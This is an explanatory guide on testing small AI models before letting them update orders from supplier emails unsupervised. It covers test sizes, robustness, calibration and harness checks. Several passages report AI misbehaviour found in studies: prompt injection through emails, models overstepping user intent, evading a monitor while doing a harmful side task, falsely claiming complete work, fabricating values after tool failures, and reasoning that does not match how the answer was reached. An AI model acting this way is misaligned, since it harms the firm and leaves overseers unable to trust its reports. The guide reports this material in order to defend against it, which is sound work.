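The firm should choose the number of runs before the test starts. If it keeps adding emails until the numbers look good enough, a poor model gets several chances to pass by luck.

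A short test also rejects good models. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time is good enough for the email job, but it has only a 19 percent chance of handling 165 emails without a failure. A test of 1,000 emails that allows ten failures still supports the 98.2 percent target, and the same model passes it 58 percent of the time. The model fees for 1,000 emails are $3.60. The correct answers needed for grading cost $833 in wages, because a clerk who spends two minutes per email needs about 33 hours to produce them. If clerks still do the job by hand, their ordinary work supplies a first set of answers.

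These calculations need a different email for each run. If the firm tests 33 emails three times each and sees no failures, it has 99 successful runs, but it can't claim 97 percent. If the model always misreads 3 percent of emails and gets the rest right, a sample of 33 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of those emails, compared with 5 percent for a sample of 99 different emails.

The formula for correlated votes in the previous section can also be used to calculate how much information repeated runs provide. In the coding agent's results, about a third of the variation came from differences between runs of the same task and the rest from differences between tasks, which gives a correlation of about 0.66. Four runs of one task then provide as much information as 1.3 runs of different tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues attributed 78 percent of the variation to differences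 between tasks, so five runs of one task provided only as much information as 1.2 runs of different tasks.

The usual margin of error is misleading for these data. The standard formula treats the coding agent's 512 runs in one session as independent and gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. *Contain, Conform, Compare* puts it at 1.0 point for measuring how much the score would change if the same 128 tasks were run again. For estimating how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, the correct figure is about 3 points. The email job gets new emails every night, so the firm needs the margin for new tasks.

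*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, handles this with a cluster bootstrap. The tester averages the repeats for each task, draws a random sample of tasks with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and calculates the overall average. The tester repeats the sampling thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages gives the margin. Emails from one supplier tend to resemble each other, so the firm should sample suppliers, each with all its emails, instead of single emails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also carries uncertainty from repeated attempts to tasks to scenarios.

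The share of failures that the harness flags, which largely determines the nightly cost, is even harder to estimate. A test of 500 emails at a 97 percent success rate produces about 15 failures. If the harness flags 12 of them, the best estimate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 52 to 96 percent. The expected loss could be anywhere from about $50 to $300 a night. The firm can narrow this range by collecting failures from other nights, as long as a clerk has looked for the ones the harness missed.

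### Comparing two models

When two models process the same emails, the firm should compare them email by email. Say model A fails on 20 of 1,000 emails and model B on 30, and 12 of the failures are on the same emails. Then B fails on 18 emails that A gets right, and A fails on 8 that B gets right. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use to compare settings, looks only at the emails where the results differ:

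(18 − 8)² / (18 + 8) = 3.85

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so this result is just enough to prefer A. Comparing the two totals without the pairing would not have shown a significant difference.

Small differences between separate tests mean little. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an unchanged agent that ran the same customer service tasks twice, three days apart. Its average success didn't change, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 points. In Sediqin and colleagues' first set of repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed between pass, partial and fail on 25 percent of 87 tasks. When they repeated 50 of those tasks in a second set, the results changed on 46 percent.

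They also found that, for all five models, when a recorded pass came from a task with unstable results, the repeated runs scored lower on average. A similar effect appears when a firm tests several models and picks the highest scorer, because the winner probably had some luck. The firm should therefore test the winner again on new emails and use the second score to decide whether the job can run without a clerk.

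## Testing with changed inputs, tool faults and hostile text

Testing on a random sample of recent emails shows how the model handles the firm's current mail when the database search works. Later, a new supplier may write in fragments, the search may time out, or a stranger may send an email meant to misdirect the model. The firm can prepare by introducing such problems into its test emails and tools and comparing the results with those from the original test.

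### Three kinds of change

Rabanser and colleagues reran the tasks from their 15-model study after making three kinds of change, none of which altered the right answer.

In the first test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. The main results use versions that imitate hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. For example, a carefully worded question about the population of a capital city became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". In the customer service tasks, the simulated customer wrote this way throughout the conversation.

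They also triggered a fault on each tool call with probability 0.2. Of these faults, 30 percent were timeouts, 25 percent server errors, 20 percent rate-limit errors, 15 percent network failures, and 10 percent partial, unreadable or empty results.

The third test changed names and formats. In the airline tasks, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and each result arrived inside an extra layer of data. The agent had to use the new names in its calls, and the software translated them back, so the database stayed the same.

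The fault test is milder than a probability of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's outline of the code, the software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance that a fault reaches the agent on any call is

0.2 × (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.021

At that rate, about 16 percent of eight-call runs would contain a fault the agent has to handle, compared with 83 percent without the retries.

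### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues score each kind of change with the same ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

Dividing by the baseline lets testers compare a strong model with a weak one, but it can make a serious decline look small. If the email job succeeds on 97 percent of clean emails and 94 percent of reworded ones, its robustness is 0.97, but its failures have doubled from 15 to 30 a night and the expected loss from $144 to $288.

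The cap at 1 also means that chance alone can pull the average score below 1, because a model that happens to do worse on the changed tasks loses points, while one that happens to do better gains none. This matters most in small tests. With the 26 tasks from τ-bench, one task is worth almost four percentage points in a single pass.

Models handled faults and format changes better than rewording. Most scored close to 1 on both for τ-bench and also scored high on GAIA. Scores for rewording varied much more. Rewording cost most leading models little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA.

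Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each test gives the agent. A reworded request to change a flight still leads to one of a few possible tool calls. In GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and get further from the answer with every step. The email job also has few tools, so rewording should affect it less.

The high scores for faults are weaker evidence that the email job would keep working on a night when its tools fail. Few faults reached the agents, and nine in ten of them came with an error message. The database search in the email job could return only half of a supplier's orders, with no sign that the rest are missing. Ye and Dang found a similar fault in a search service that ignored a badly written filter. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the format test also left out redesigned databases,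 new versions of a tool and documents with a new layout.

The studies reworded the user's request. In the email job, the firm writes its instructions once but the suppliers' emails vary, so the test should mainly reword the emails.

The random sample already contains some badly written emails, so the measured success rate includes the model's failures on them. Testing with reworded emails helps to predict how that rate would change if badly written emails became more common. Suppose a model handles 98.5 percent of ordinary emails correctly, against a target of 98.2 percent. If a new supplier who writes in fragments starts to send a tenth of the mail, and the model handles 90 percent of those emails correctly, its overall success rate falls to about 97.7 percent, below the target.

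### Small models compared with large ones

In this study, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency did not. That is a reason for caution about small models, though the difference partly reflects age, since three of the five small models dated from 2024, compared with two of the ten larger ones. The only small model from 2026 was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results therefore can't show how much less robust or safe a current small model is because of its size.

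On GAIA, robustness to faults and format changes was about the same on easy and hard tasks, but robustness to rewording varied more between them. The firm can therefore probably test faults with simple emails, but it should include difficult ones among the emails it rewords.

### Scoring broken rules

Some violations do much more harm than others, so Rabanser and colleagues measure frequency and severity separately. GPT-4o checked the record of each run against a list of rules. The compliance score is the share of runs with no violation.

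To measure severity, GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low severity, with a weight of 0.25. Ratings up to 8 count as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and anything higher has a weight of 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst one counts. The combined score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average weight in those runs)

Suppose that in 500 emails, model A commits eight low-severity violations, one medium and one high, each in a different run. Violations occur in 2 percent of runs and have an average weight of 0.35, which gives a safety score of 0.993. Model B commits only two violations, both high-severity, and scores 0.996. B's score is better even though it committed twice as many high-severity violations as A. The firm should therefore count high-severity violations separately and compare that count with the limit of zero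 it set at the start.

The τ-bench rules required making only the changes a customer had asked for, getting amounts right, checking identity, and refusing to bend policy under pressure. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, such as refunding more than the customer paid. Rabanser and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic, which is another reason to leave calculations to ordinary code.

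Recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But each model had only 130 runs, too few to rule out serious violations in 1% of runs.

The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. In the email job, the grader can avoid most of that uncertainty by finding most violations in the log of tool requests. A clerk then has to judge only the unclear cases, such as whether the sender was entitled to cancel an order.

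### Hostile text in the inbox

Rabanser and colleagues tested accidents and natural variation but not deliberate attacks. The main attack on a model that reads outside material is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the model act against its user's wishes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks through a large public competition. They list emails, documents and code repositories among the sources that expose agents to prompt injection.

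The email job is an easy target because anyone who knows the firm's address can send text to the model. Nobody is watching to notice an odd email, or to see that the model has started doing something unrelated to orders.

A model that resists hostile instructions in a chat may not resist them in an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through chat but more when they came through tools and outside content. The firm should look for test results on attacks through tools and outside content.

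Small models can improve a great deal at resisting hostile text. Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, with Haiku 4.5 from the year before on two tests. The first is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan made with the British and American government AI institutes. For the second, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. The figures below are the attackers' success rates, so lower is better.

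| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained attacker, coding, per attempt | 58% | below 0.1% |
| Trained attacker, computer use, per attempt | 19% | below 0.1% |

Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's most advanced models against the trained attacker. But it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* also reports. Attackers succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Opus 5.5, a seventh of the rate for Haiku 5.5.

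Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 24.4 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 4.0 percent when it used tools, and 0.2 percent when it was coding.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the trained attacker's near-total failure at computer use. Part of the gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. But to succeed 24.4 percent of the time within 15 attempts, attackers need an average success rate of at least 1.8 percent per attempt, which is about 18 times the maximum in the other test. The attacks or the scenarios must therefore have differed. One possible reason is that the automated attacker had learned from older models, and its methods may have worked better on them than on Haiku 5.5. The benchmark gives the more cautious estimate.

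Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for operating a browser or desktop to fill in forms, enter data and move information between programs. If the model did the firm's email job that way, it would be working where attackers succeeded most often. Using tools that search and update the order system's database directly would put it closer to the 4.0 percent category.

Tests for an inbox should also measure repeated attempts, because an attacker whose email fails can easily send a different one. For Claude Opus 5, a large model released in July, the attack success rate was 0.2 percent on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The firm shouldn't multiply either figure by its 500 emails a night, because the benchmark covers only attacks and nearly all of those emails come from suppliers who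 aren't attacking anyone.

In the July results, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 models were less resistant. If the benchmark didn't change between July and October, the small Haiku 5.5 resists attacks better than these large models did. Size seems to matter within one maker's family, but the maker's training can matter more. The firm can't assume that three small models at the same price are equally safe to run unsupervised on an inbox.

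Most of the Haiku figures are for the model without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. These safeguards may help considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A firm that builds its own harness should find out which safeguards it gets before relying on such a result. The same article reports that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The firm should therefore assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and limit in advance what the model is allowed to do.

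Safety reports also give figures for malicious users, which are easy to confuse with these. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 percent of the harmful computer tasks Anthropic asked it to carry out. That rate is weak evidence of how the model would handle the email job, where the user is honest and the hostile text comes from someone else.

### Going beyond the task

A model can go beyond its instructions even when there is no attacker. While updating one order, it might also change an implausible date on another. The new date might be right, but nobody will know to check it.

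In its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports on safety testing before release, OpenAI found that the new models went beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, taking or attempting actions the user hadn't requested. The rates were still low, but they show that a newer model can be worse in this respect while doing better work.

The next generation seems to have reversed the trend. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as their users intend. OpenAI chose difficult situations for these tests, including tasks likely to bring out dishonesty, so the results don't show how often the models misbehave in normal use. It also tested for deception in coding at maximum reasoning effort, so that result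 may not apply to a firm that runs Luna at a low setting to save money.

The firm needs to test several kinds of "out of scope" behavior separately. OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the company's largest model, lists unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls. OpenAI's October safety update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate tests for obeying restrictions and respecting warnings. In the email job, a model might obey a rule against changing prices but ignore a warning that an order is locked.

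Unauthorized contact with other agents is a newer concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model looks for other agents' messages and whether it responds to them when it shouldn't. A supplier's agent may well write some of the emails in the nightly job. The model should extract the new delivery date from such an email and let a clerk handle any invitation to negotiate.

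Anthropic tested a more deliberate kind of overstepping, in which a model carries out a harmful side task during its assigned work and tries to evade an automated monitor. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6 percent of the time on one test, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. On this measure, the small model is safer to leave unwatched. The result also suggests that the firm should log the model's reasoning wherever the maker provides it.

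### A small test set for the email job

The firm can build its own test from a random sample of 50 emails it has already graded. Running each email 20 times makes 1,000 runs and costs about $3.60 in model fees.

| Change | What the tester does | Runs per email | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeats the original email | 5 | The correct update |
| Wording | Writes five versions with typos, fragments or imperfect English | 5 | The same update |
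| Formats | Renames fields in the search results and changes how dates appear | 3 | The same update |
| Tool errors | Makes the search or the update time out | 2 | A successful retry or a flag |
| Bad data, no error | Returns an empty or incomplete list of orders | 3 | A flag and no update |
| Hostile text | Adds a request for something the model may not do | 1 | The genuine update only, with a flag |
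| Temptation | Adds an obvious mistake to an unrelated order | 1 | The other order stays unchanged |

The five repeats of the original email show how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Without them, the firm might blame the rewordings for differences that would have appeared anyway.

Another model can write the rewordings, as GPT-4o did for Rabanser and colleagues, but someone has to check that each one still contains the order number and the date. At 20 seconds each, a clerk will need about 83 minutes to check all 250 versions, at a cost of $35. New date formats also have to be checked. If "03/04" could mean March or April, the model should flag it unless the firm knows which format that supplier uses.

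The robustness ratio doesn't suit the rows where the right result is a flag, because it counts a run without a correct update as a failure. Suppose the search returns nothing for 50 emails during an outage. A model that flags all of them creates $100 of work for a clerk. If it instead guessed all 50 orders wrong and flagged none, the errors would cost $2,000. Accuracy is zero in both cases, so the firm should count correct updates, flagged cases and silent failures separately.

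For the hostile emails, the tester can give the model a dummy tool that appears to change bank details but only records the request. The tester can then see whether the model tried to change them, which wouldn't be visible in a harness without such a tool. The dummy tool makes the test less like the real job, so the tester should also run the same emails through the normal harness.

Fifty emails are enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, such as ten percentage points, but could easily miss a drop of three points. They are even less informative about attacks. If all 50 hostile emails fail, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be almost 6 percent, and a determined attacker will probably write better ones than the firm's staff. The hostile emails are more useful for checking the harness, which should reject any forbidden change in the model's output, flag the email and leave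 the database unchanged.

Some results will lead to new rules. For example, if the model does badly on emails that contain only a fragment of text and no order number, the harness can send those to a clerk. The firm should rerun the test set whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the order software. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating such tests at regular intervals even when the agent stays the same, because the systems and documents it works with keep changing.

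## Checking whether the model knows and reports its failures

The harness's rules can't catch the model when it picks the wrong one of a supplier's two open orders. Such an email can reach a clerk in time only if the model flags its doubt. Without any flags, a 97 percent success rate means 15 silent failures a night, costing $600. If the model flagged exactly those 15 emails, they would cost about $30.

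The simplest way to get such flags is to ask the model, after each email, how likely its update is to be right. In their 15-model study, Rabanser and colleagues likewise asked each agent to rate its confidence once it had finished. The harness can then hold any update whose confidence falls below a threshold. The firm can use the emails it has already graded to test whether this works.

### Three measures of confidence

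Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. To measure it, the tester groups emails with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share the model got right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

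where *n_b* is the number of emails in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model states 95 percent on 60 emails and gets 57 right, which is exactly 95 percent. It states 90 percent on another 40 and gets only 30 right, a gap of 15 points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06.

Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a model gets four emails right with confidences of 95, 90, 90 and 70 percent, and one wrong with a confidence of 80 percent, the success has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs,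 so the AUROC is 0.75.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the same five emails, it is

(0.05² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.15

A lower Brier score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also improves when a model makes fewer mistakes. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and always states 97 percent confidence scores 0.029, or 0.971 on the reversed scale, even though its stated confidence can't be used to tell failures from successes. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so a firm should also look at the AUROC.

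### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose two models each get 450 of the night's 500 emails right. Model A's stated confidence is 90 percent for every email. Model B's is 98 percent for 400 emails, of which it gets 392 right, and 58 percent for the other 100, of which it gets 58 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.064 |
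| Failures found by checking 100 emails | about 10 | 42 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but a clerk with time to check 100 emails can only pick them at random from model A's output. With model B, the clerk checks the 100 emails for which the model reported low confidence and finds most of the failures.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix. If a model states 60 percent confidence when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, the firm can set the threshold at 55 percent and catch every failure. The firm can also replace each stated figure with the measured success rate at that level. These corrections can't distinguish between two emails with the same stated confidence.

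Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and that Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, but not noticeably on the general assistant tasks of GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The Princeton team's summary of the study, *Key Findings*, suggests that developers haven't yet made discrimination an explicit goal.

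The email job is closer to τ-bench because both have a few fixed tools and a database to update. But the study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, and a strong model fails few of them, which leaves little data for measuring discrimination. Errors in the reference answers can also make an agent look overconfident by marking its correct work wrong, which is why calibration improved more than most other measures when the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

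### Choosing a threshold

To choose a confidence threshold, the firm can plot the error rate against the share of results it accepts. The tester sorts the graded emails from highest to lowest confidence and calculates the error rate for the top tenth, then the top fifth, and so on up to the full set. If the confidence figures separate correct results from errors well, the curve stays near zero for most of its length and rises at the end. A flat curve means the figures are useless for flagging errors.

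The table gives invented results for a test of 1,000 emails with 30 failures. The costs are for a night of 500 emails with no other checks. A clerk reads each flagged update in 20 seconds, which costs 14 cents, and fixing a failure costs another $2.

| Share accepted | Failures accepted | Error rate among accepted | Nightly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 3.0% | $600 |
| 95% | 15 | 1.6% | $318 |
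| 90% | 9 | 1.0% | $208 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.5% | $120 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.2% | $77 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.3% | $91 |
| 0% | 0 | none accepted | $99 |

The cheapest choice is to accept the 60 percent of updates with the highest confidence and have a clerk read the rest. The same costs give a general rule. If *q* is the chance that an update is wrong, accepting it costs $40*q* on average and flagging it costs $0.14 + $2*q*. These are equal when

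q = 0.14 / 38 ≈ 0.0037

so the harness should accept an update only if it is at least 99.6 percent likely to be right. If the model is well calibrated, 99.6 percent is the threshold. Otherwise, the firm should keep flagging more emails as long as each additional batch contains at least one failure in about 270. Going from 80 to 60 percent accepted, the clerk reads 200 more of the test emails and finds three failures. The next 200 contain none.

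The saving over reading everything is only $22 a night, and it depends on how well the model's confidence figures separate correct updates from wrong ones. In these invented results they do so well, with an AUROC of about 0.90. The estimated saving also rests on one failure among 600 accepted emails, so the true error rate could be almost 0.8 percent, and at that rate reading every update would cost less. The firm should therefore choose the threshold on one set of emails and check it on another. It also needs a model whose confidence figures vary, because if they are always 95 or 100 percent, there is only one threshold to choose.

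### Confidence in small models

A firm can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, looking at the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or running the model several times and checking whether the answers agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared such signals in Gemma 3 4B, a downloadable model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57 percent correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on 98 percent of the questions.

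| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities over the first token | 0.701 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.774 |
| Simple classifier reading the model's internal values | 0.805 |

The model's internal values therefore contained far more information about its mistakes than its stated confidence did. A firm that runs a downloadable model can use token probabilities or internal values, but may not have access to them with a hosted model.

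Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, but this figure is misleading for unsupervised work because "agreement" here means the number of samples that match the answer key. Without an answer key, a harness can only check whether the samples match each other, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

The first attempt to train the model to state its confidence more accurately failed. Cacioli had planned to train only on questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence and the model couldn't learn when to state low confidence. Its AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli added questions the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. But this second experiment wasn't in the registered plan, the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and the AUROC was only 0.616 on a different set of questions.

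After training, the model almost always gave its confidence as either 5 or 95 percent. It gave 5 percent to 77 percent of its wrong answers, but also to 22 percent of its right ones. If those rates held in the email job and a clerk read only the low-confidence updates, the clerk would read about 120 a night and three or four failures would still get through. The total cost would be about $177, compared with $99 for reading every update. An AUROC that would be respectable in a paper may therefore be too low to save the firm money.

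Other studies also found that small models are overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right 16 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.78 for its stated confidence and 0.50 for its token probabilities. The study also notes that a program can use the confidence figure only if it can read it in the model's reply. In the email job, the harness should flag any update without a readable figure.

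Asking the model to judge its own answer can improve estimates of its confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) showed models their own answers to multiple-choice science questions and measured the probability they gave to "True" rather than "False". For the small model Phi-2, this method had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the error fell only from 0.38 to 0.34.

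A stated confidence figure can also leave out useful detail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates an average confidence from the probabilities of all ten possible first digits of the figure. If the model gives a 70 percent probability to 9 and 30 percent to 6, the average is about 0.86, although the model would most likely write a figure in the nineties. Training the models to state better confidence raised the AUROC of this average from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the calibration error of a method that combines several samples fell from 0.31 to 0.18, which is still large.

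Researchers do not agree on which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, another in which token probabilities worked better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples beat stated confidence. It also shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. The firm should therefore record every available signal during its own test and compare their curves.

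Comparing samples can miss errors in office work because a model may make the same mistake each time. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, an analysis for Toloka, a company that sells AI data and testing, de la Gueronniere (2026) examined repeated runs by 18 models on private business tasks. When a GPT or Claude model passed a task in some runs but failed it at least twice, all the failing runs had the same wrong value in the same field 74 percent of the time. Across all 18 models, the figure was 57 percent. The weaker downloadable models were less consistent in their mistakes, so comparing samples may catch more of a small model's errors.

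### False reports of success

An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it has done. If the harness accepts that message without checking it, a false report hides the failure.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Every set fitted within every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A program then checked the log of each run and counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line that appeared only in that file.

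By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of runs. The table shows results for four small or low-priced models and two large ones, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
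| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |

The small models weren't clearly less honest than the large ones. Luna was about half as likely as Sol to read every file, but in runs where they missed files, each reported it only about one time in 20. Comparisons between makers are less certain, because OpenAI's models ran in OpenAI's own software and the downloadable models ran in Anthropic's. A separate model classified the agents' claims, though the record of which files they had read came from the logs.

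Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. When a small model searches documents for a larger one, the larger model may repeat a false claim that the review was complete. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them.

Toloka's results suggest that a model's report of success is almost no evidence that it succeeded. For 16 of the 18 models, the rate of reported success differed by less than five percentage points between passed and failed runs. Models from makers other than OpenAI reported success on 28 to 45 percent of their failed runs, apart from one weak model with a lower rate. GPT models did so on about 12 percent, but they also reported success less often than the other models when they had succeeded.

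The models gave few other signs of trouble. They took about as many turns on tasks they failed as on tasks they passed. Claude models gave up or handed the task to a person on 6 to 8 percent of their failures, and GPT models did so on 1 percent or less.

These figures come from a vendor's blog, and outsiders can't rerun the private tasks. Some of the grading may also be wrong. De la Gueronniere lists 187 tasks on which at least 12 models agreed on an answer different from the official one, and removing those tasks raised the leading models' scores by 12 to 14 points. If some runs marked as failures were correct, it would be harder to tell honest reports from false ones. The general finding is still plausible because it fits research on other tasks.

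Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. Among the agent designs that explicitly signaled completion, 76 percent of failures included a false report of success. Agents often read the data, changed nothing, and reported that the job was done. Easier tasks had more false reports because the agents stopped after looking at very little.

A second model that reads the closing message is likely to accept it, because a confident message looks the same whether or not it is true. The record of actions is more useful. A classifier based on the sequence of tool calls identified false reports in AppWorld with an AUROC of 0.95. In the email job, the harness can compare the model's report with the harness's log. If the model reports two changes and the log contains one update, the harness sends the email to a clerk.

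The firm can also reduce false reports by making failures obvious to the model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended most on whether the tool's response was clearly marked as a failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt reduced these fabrications by about a factor of ten. None of the nine production prompts in the study's audit included instructions for handling a tool failure.

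The email prompt could include an instruction to reply "SEARCH FAILED" whenever the search results are missing or unusable, and the harness could flag every reply that contains those words. The tester can then measure how often the model follows the instruction, using the emails with incomplete search results from the earlier test set.

Developers have also reduced false reports through training. OpenAI tested its models for misleading claims about coding work, including false claims that they had completed actions, run checks or were still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Luna made such claims more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to say so nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

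OpenAI chose these coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, so the ratio is a poor guide to ordinary work. It also doesn't show the actual rate, since a fall from 60 to 20 percent and a fall from 3 to 1 percent are both threefold. The larger Sol improved more between the same two generations, by a factor of nearly eight on the coding test and nearly 16 on the search test, so a firm can't assume that a small model is as honest as the flagship in the same family.

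### Written reasoning as evidence

A reasoning model also writes an account of how it reached its answer, and a clerk may take a sensible explanation as evidence that the update is right. But the model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. It might pick an order because it comes first in the search results, and write that the quantities match when they don't. If the first result happens to be the right order, the update is correct, but the same habit will produce an error when the right order is listed lower.

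The model's written reasons may also have little to do with how it produced the answer. OpenAI tests for this by changing a task, such as by adding a hint, and checking whether the change affects the model's answers. A second model then reads the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

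Another of OpenAI's tests shows that a model's written reasoning can have little connection to its answer. OpenAI prompted Astra to think about something other than the trivia question it was given. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

The reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, models that could read it were much better at detecting misbehavior than models that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally revealed more. At medium effort, Astra often wrote very little reasoning or none, so a firm that uses a low setting to save money may have less to inspect.

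It is unclear how far these findings apply to small models. OpenAI did not include GPT-6 Luna when it tested how well models can control their written reasoning. Astra, which had greater control, was also better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. A small model may depend more on its written steps, which would make them a better guide to its answers, but this is a guess.

The firm could test this by taking 50 emails from suppliers with several open orders and running each one with the candidate orders listed in one sequence, then in reverse. It should run each version a few times, because some choices will change by chance. If the model's choice changes with the sequence but its reasoning cites quantities or dates, the explanation is unreliable.

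In service, the harness can flag an update when the model's reasoning shows doubt, since checking one update costs only 14 cents. It shouldn't release an update that failed another check just because the reasoning sounds confident. A quotation from the email is better evidence than the model's explanation, because code can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the email, and a clerk can see within seconds whether it supports the new date.

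## Matching small models to roles as they improve

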